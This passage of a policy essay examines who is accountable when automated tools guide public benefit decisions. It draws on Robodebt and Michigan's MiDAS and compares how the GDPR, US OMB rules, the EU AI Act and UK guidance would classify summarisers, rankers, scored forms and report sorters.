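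The NACC cleared Morrison of corruption and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. That does not contradict the Royal Commission, because a minister can neglect a duty to check without being corrupt. Together, the two findings illustrate the problem of many hands, since the minister could blame bad advice and the officials who wrote it could blame pressure from ministers.

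In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in publicly funded compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, an average of A$3,800 each. Lawsuits over the scheme have cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments are due before the end of 2026, as AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported, and Parliament passed a law in September to protect them from tax and income tests (see OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). Compensation on that scale gives a government a strong financial reason to avoid another Robodebt, but an individual official has much less reason because she pays none of it.

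Legislators also have unfinished work. After the NACC's report, the independent MP Kate Chaney argued that Australia needs a law requiring transparency, safeguards and oversight for automated decisions (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). Almost three years earlier, the Royal Commission had asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework.

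### MiDAS and the companies behind it

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the fraud-detection system that left the state with $75 million in liability. Brown and colleagues report that it made about 48,000 accusations of fraud, five times as many as the previous system, and that a state review later found 93 percent of its fraud findings wrong. The Michigan cases also raise the questions of whether individual officials can be liable and whether the companies that built the system can be.

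Claimants sued both. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed the due process claim against individual officials to proceed because the right to notice and a hearing was already clear. As in the Arkansas case, the court decided only that the officials had to defend themselves.

Companies are harder to hold accountable. The constitutional right to due process restrains governments, so a claimant must show that a company acted closely enough with the state to share its duties. She also has no contract with the company. If an agency orders software that treats an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud, the company can say that it built what the customer wanted. That defence is fair if the company did only what the agency ordered, but poor if it knew its system was accusing innocent people or had advertised the system as a replacement for human checks.

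In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages directly from the state for violating the state constitution. It makes sense for the agency to compensate claimants first, but it should be able to recover part of the cost from a vendor at fault. Recovery depends on the contract, and an agency has little leverage after signing, so it should first negotiate access to the scoring rules, a duty for the vendor to report defects, and the vendor's share of the cost of errors.

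### "People, not AI systems"

Governments now often state that responsibility stays with people. Scotland published new guidance for its public sector in the summer of 2026. Fairless (2026), in *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector*, addressed it to managers and policy teams as well as digital specialists. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states that "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions."

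The guidance changes very little in law. Nobody could discipline or sue a language model before it, and agencies already answered for their decisions. It does rule out the excuse that the computer decided, and a manager can cite it to a colleague who uses that excuse. But "people" could mean the worker, her manager or the minister, so an agency that wanted its caseworkers to take the blame for the software's failures could quote the sentence to them.

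The conditions attached to it are more useful. The people responsible for a service should be able to understand, challenge and override the AI's output. Public bodies should not rely on AI where nobody can explain or properly review the decision. Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026) also highlights the advice that choosing not to use AI can be the right decision. These conditions cover authority and, in part, information. The principles do not mention how long a review should take or what happens to a worker who disagrees too often, although a generous reading of "meaningful human review" would include both.

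The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) comes closer to naming someone. It tells each organisation to be clear about who has responsibility for overseeing AI and access to the right expertise. If Doyle's agency followed that advice, it would have to name the person responsible for the summariser before using it on any files. Her daughter could then ask that person how often the summaries leave something out, and whether anyone had checked.

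## Should a tool that guides but does not decide be classed as low-risk?

An agency that has named the official responsible for a tool must still work out how many safeguards the tool needs. The argument for light treatment has five steps:

1. The harm to an applicant comes from the decision.
2. A person makes the decision.
3. That person can correct the tool, and does.
4. Heavy duties on modest tools delay useful ones and keep workers on worse manual processes.
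5. So a tool that only guides a decision should carry light duties.

Vendors, governments and scholars have all defended parts of the case for classing such tools as low-risk. Bostian, who works for the government contractor Maximus, writes that in successful projects "technology assists humans; it does not decide for them." According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on M-25-21, Chief AI Officers should promote "lower risk AI" and stop "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general, and that the 2026 amendments did little except give more time.

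### Where the harm comes from

A score in a database does not by itself reduce anyone's care. Marian Doyle lost six hours of care a week when a worker approved 10 hours instead of 16, and until then the error in her file might never have affected her. On this view, the safeguards should apply to the decision, through written reasons and an appeal, whatever software the worker was using.

But some people are harmed even when the decision about them is correct. The man with the muscle disease was awarded the correct hours but broke his hip while waiting for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists putting people "in a less prioritised category" among the dangers of benefit tools, along with wrongly finding them ineligible. An appeal rarely helps in such cases, because people seldom know their place in a queue.

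A defender can reasonably answer that leaving a file until later is also a decision, but it is then harder to claim that a person made it. No official chose to leave the man's file for nine weeks. The software set the order, and the workers opened whichever file came next. The argument therefore suits a summariser much better than a queue sorter, because a summariser affects the outcome through a choice that somebody makes.

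### Who makes the decision

The claim that a person decides is usually true in law, but it can mean little in practice. ICE officers kept their power to release people, yet releases halved after an update stopped the software from recommending release. Australian delegates sign a funding class that they cannot change.

The best reply is that officials have always relied on material that other people prepared. A junior colleague who summarized Doyle's 140 pages might also have left out the note about the shower. Nobody would say the colleague had made the decision, or ask for an impact assessment of the colleague's work.

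Comparing the model to a colleague who summarises records seems fair for a single file. The comparison is weaker over a year, because twenty colleagues would leave out different things, while one model might leave out physiotherapists' notes in all 40,000 files. The worker can also ask a colleague what else was in the records.

### Whether the person corrects the tool

An agency can establish from its own rules that workers are allowed to correct a tool, but it needs evidence to know whether they actually do, and the evidence is mixed. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed families whose displayed scores were too low, while caseworkers in Los Angeles followed many wrong suggestions on questions they could probably have answered alone. People seem to do best when they have information the tool lacks and are free to act on it.

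A defender of the tool does not need to show that workers catch all its mistakes, though. Suppose workers without a tool get 10 of every 100 files wrong. They then start using a tool that is wrong on 12. They catch half of its mistakes but overrule 2 correct suggestions, which leaves 8 wrong files. Over 40,000 cases, that is 800 fewer wrong decisions than without the tool.

Reducing wrong decisions from 4,000 to 3,200 is a good reason to use the tool, but not to class it as low-risk. The 3,200 people who now get a wrong decision may not all be among the 4,000 who would have got one before. If half of them are not, the tool has harmed 1,600 people whom the old process would have treated correctly. Similarly, a new drug can be better than the old one on average but still need a trial, because some patients may do worse on it.

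The claim about correction therefore holds for some tools in some offices, and an agency that relies on it should have to show that it holds in its own office.

### What the duties cost

Critics sometimes give the complaint about delay less sympathy than it deserves. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reported that Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Even critics of these systems describe benefits that a delay would postpone. When US states expanded Medicaid, many used their food assistance records to find adults who probably qualified and sent them a shorter form. The National Health Law Program credits this with raising participation by hundreds of thousands of people.

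The objection that a higher risk class brings heavy duties is much stronger for a small town than for a national benefits agency, as a rough calculation shows. The Home Office's summariser saved 23 minutes a case. At that rate, an agency with 40,000 cases a year would save about 15,300 hours. Suppose the higher class requires staff to read 200 complete files, each as long as Doyle's, to see what the summaries leave out. That would take about 470 hours, or 3 percent of one year's saving. A small agency with 500 cases a year would save only about 190 hours annually, so the same test would use up nearly two and a half years of savings.

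Large agencies do manage to use tools in the higher-risk class. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec (2026), and Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of them, including one called "Summarization of Clinical Data". But these inventories omit any tools that agencies gave up on because of the paperwork, and nobody seems to have counted those.

Some of the tools that defenders have in mind would not be subject to the heavy duties anyway. Bostian's main example is a county that faced a sudden rush of referrals to a training programme for people on food assistance. Robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps, saved the county's staff thousands of hours. OMB expressly excludes that kind of software from its definition of AI.

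The claim that the manual process is worse also needs checking for each tool. The National Health Law Program reports that when Missouri let legal aid lawyers preview a new assessment tool, they quickly found coding flaws that would have made thousands of people ineligible. In that case, a delay protected people. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment to compare a tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process and to cover the effects of not using AI. An agency that believes its old process is worse can use that assessment to show it.

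The argument does not justify classing every tool that only guides a decision as low-risk. It supports limiting duties to those an agency has the resources to meet, with lighter duties where a person really makes the decision and has the means to check the tool's output.

### Four tools under four tests

The legal tests sort such tools very differently. Take four invented examples:

- A language model summarises an applicant's records for a worker who decides on a benefit.
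- A machine-learning model predicts how long a child would stay with each of 12 available foster families and ranks the families for a social worker, who chooses one.
- A nurse fills in a structured health assessment, and a points table turns the answers into a score, which officials use to set the amount of care.
- A machine-learning model reads reports from teachers and neighbours who are worried about a child, and sets the order in which staff open them.

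The table assumes that each set of rules binds the agency. "Yes" means that the relevant duties apply to the tool under the test. In Britain, the only such duty is to publish a record.

| Tool | "Solely automated" (GDPR) | "A principal basis" (US) | "Materially influencing" (EU AI Act) | "Meaningfully assists" (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File summariser | Probably not | Yes, unless the worker reviews the records | No, if the worker must review the records | Yes |
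| Foster ranker | Yes, if social workers nearly always pick the top family | Yes, unless the social worker's own review justifies the choice | Yes, if this is a listed use, which is unclear | Yes |
| Scored health form | Yes, if officials nearly always follow the score | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Sorter of concerns | Yes, if staff never reach the lowest reports | Probably yes | Probably not | Yes |

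Whether the summariser is low-risk in the US depends on what workers do with the originals. If a manager cuts the time for each file from two and a half hours to 20 minutes, the tool probably becomes high-impact, even if the software stays the same. The EU exemption depends more on the provider's intended use, so it could still apply after the same change. The GDPR is the least likely to apply, because a summary doesn't recommend anything. In Britain, the tool needs a record no matter how carefully the worker reads.

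The foster ranker is the hardest case under the AI Act. The Commission's discussion of public benefits and services gives no example about foster care, and two of its other examples support opposite answers. A tool that ranks applicants for particular social housing units is high-risk, but one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services is not a listed use, because it helps deliver a service and does not judge who is eligible. Like the housing tool, the ranker uses personal data to allocate scarce homes. But a child in care is already entitled to a home, so the provider could argue that nobody's eligibility is in question. That argument would fail if the tool also helped decide which children qualified for a specialist placement. If the ranker is a listed use, it could not use the exemption for minor tasks, because predicting how a family will cope is profiling.

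Under the GDPR and the US memo, the answer depends on how much the social worker relies on the ranking. The agency would need to know how often she passes over the family at the top, and what she would have chosen without the ranking. Any notes she wrote on the families before she saw the ranking would help show what she would have chosen.

The scored form may control the result more tightly than any of the other tools, yet only the GDPR is likely to cover it because, unlike the US and EU rules on AI, the GDPR also covers software that only follows written rules. The answer under the AI rules would change if the vendor added a learned model that chose the nurse's next question or adjusted the points, and the answer under the GDPR would change if officials regularly departed from the score for good reasons.

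The sorter's effect depends mainly on how many reports the staff can read. If 300 arrive each day and staff read them all by the evening, the order makes little difference. If staff can read only 240, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,200 after 20 working days, made up mostly of reports the model ranked low. For the children in those reports, the ranking has the same effect as a decision not to look. That would strengthen the case under both the GDPR and the US memo, although a court might still doubt that a place in a queue is a "decision".

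The sorter probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list because of where the agency uses it. The list includes tools that classify emergency calls, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) gives the example of software that assigns urgency levels to 112 calls. It also includes tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, when used by the police or on their behalf. A similar model could therefore be high-risk in an emergency call centre or a police station but unlisted in a social services office.

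### Four ways to draw the line

A legislature that wanted to avoid these anomalies could classify every tool by the stakes of the decision it is used in, which officials could do without observing the tools in use. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* suggests suitable questions, such as whether a tool could affect someone's procedural rights or their receipt of a programme. The National Health Law Program's principles similarly cover any standardised logic that agencies use to assess access to benefits. However, this approach would waste effort. If an agency used 60 tools in its benefit decisions and only 10 could change a result, assessing all 60 equally would probably leave those 10 with less attention than they need. The software that found people who were eligible for Medicaid would also face the same duties as software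 that removed people from the programme.

Classifying by both stakes and influence avoids that waste, and the US memo and the AI Act both attempt it. But someone has to estimate the influence, usually before workers have used the tool and usually on behalf of the agency that would bear the duties. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 uses that US agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, and 445 that they kept in that class. Homeland Security (46) and Health and Human Services (13) account for more than half of the 110.

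A government can also raise the required level of influence without much public debate. OMB's 2023 draft put a listed use in the higher class if AI could "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome. The final 2024 memo changed "meaningfully" to "significantly", and in 2025 OMB replaced the phrase with "a principal basis". The research institute Data & Society had warned against such narrowing in its *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023). It wanted the list to cover tools that influence outcomes as well as those that control them, because a human is often involved when someone's rights are at stake. It also asked OMB to add "risk assessments" to entries that mentioned only decisions, so that an agency could not exclude a detention score by arguing that the officer who used it made the decision.

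A presumption of higher risk puts the burden of proof on the agency. Tools on a list start in the higher-risk class, and an agency can remove one by publishing evidence that its influence is slight or its errors are rare. Data & Society supports starting from a list because, it argues, OMB has in effect already assessed the risks, which spares agencies a long investigation of well-known dangers.

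US agencies already work with such a list, but they can rebut the presumption with a short written explanation. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that agencies do not publish full descriptions of their analyses, so outsiders "can't double check". A duty to publish evidence would fix that, but small agencies may have too few cases for a useful trial. They could share some of the cost with other agencies that use the same product, though the National Health Law Program warns that states often borrow or buy tools that may not suit the people they will assess. Agencies with similar files could reasonably pool tests of what a summariser leaves out. Each would still have to find out whether its own workers notice the omissions.

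The remaining option is to give each kind of tool the duties that fit its role:

| Tool | Main danger | Duty that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | It leaves out a fact that would change the result | Compare a sample of summaries with complete files |
| Ranker | Workers stop considering the lower options | Have workers note their own view first, and follow up the placements |
| Scored form | Accurate answers produce an unsuitable result | Publish the table, and let officials depart from it with reasons |
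| Sorter | A serious report stays at the bottom | Read a random sample from the bottom, and set a maximum wait |

These duties are less burdensome than a full set of safeguards and more likely to reveal the fault that matters. Some defenders of assistive tools accept part of this. Bostian calls audit logs, quality checks and the monitoring of models "foundational, not optional". The drawback is complexity, because regulators would have to define the roles and vendors sell products that combine several. A company would also have an incentive to describe a ranker as a search tool if search tools had the lightest duties.

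The last two designs work well together. A presumption can determine which tools need attention, and the tool's role can determine what the agency has to test. A town with 500 cases a year could then keep its summariser after one shared test and a modest local check, while a national agency would have to show much more. Agencies would have to do unnecessary paperwork for some harmless tools. That seems acceptable, because an agency can end the paperwork by producing evidence, whereas an applicant can do very little about a tool that was never tested.

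### What a rebuttal should contain

The best evidence of a tool's influence is a trial that randomly assigns cases to workers who see its output or to workers who do not. If the tool writes summaries, the agency can also take the simpler step of measuring how often they omit a decisive fact and how often workers fail to notice the omission. Multiplying these two rates by the number of cases gives an estimate of how many people the tool will harm.

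Suppose an agency handles 40,000 cases a year, and 2 percent of the summaries, or 800, omit a fact that would change the result. The agency plants similar omissions in 100 practice files, and its workers miss 5. That rate would produce about 40 wrong results a year. With only 100 practice files, the true share missed could be as high as 11 percent, which would mean about 88 wrong results. If the workers had missed 80 of the planted omissions, the estimate would be 640. If the agency had set a limit of 100 wrong results a year beforehand, it would pass with 5 misses and fail with 80. Workers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the agency should treat the result as a low estimate.

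The agency should also publish its override log, broken down by whether the tool had favoured the applicant, and the results of any appeals in the overridden cases. A low override rate proves little on its own, as the Polish job centres showed, but it is more useful when compared with how many planted errors workers catch in practice files. If they catch most of them but almost never override the tool in real cases, either the tool is very accurate or something in the office discourages overrides, and a manager can find out which.

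An average can hide worse results for a particular group. The National Health Law Program says developers and states should have to show that a system does not widen existing disparities. Doyle's agency would then need to report the omissions separately for groups such as disabled people and people who speak little English. Reporting them separately for stroke patients would also be sensible.

Agencies without access to a vendor's code can still do most of this. OMB lets them carry out the tests it requires for high-impact tools by submitting queries to the AI and observing the output. A planted-error test requires only files and workers.

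A rebuttal should lapse when the facts behind it change. OMB's M-25-21 has a suitable definition of "significant modification", which includes a change in the conditions or context of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new model would often qualify, and so might a new group of applicants or a cut in the time workers have for each file. An expiry date, perhaps after two years, would cover slower changes, such as the retirement of staff who learned the job before the tool arrived.

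M-25-21 is less clear about reassessing tools that an agency has removed from the higher class. Agencies must plan reassessments as part of the impact assessment, which those tools do not need. In the main text, OMB tells agencies to publish a summary of each determination that removes a tool from the class, along with its justification, but to send the determination itself to OMB only on request. Yet in a table at the end of the memo, OMB tells them to report determinations directly to it every year and 30 days after a significant modification. OMB could resolve this by making the table's version binding and requiring new test results with each report.

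The agency also has to know when the language model changes, because a vendor can update it without altering anything on the worker's screen. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that OMB's memos govern agencies, and that binding a private contractor typically requires procurement rules that carry into the contract. A benefits agency should therefore require its vendor to give notice before replacing the model and to keep the old version running until the agency has repeated its tests.
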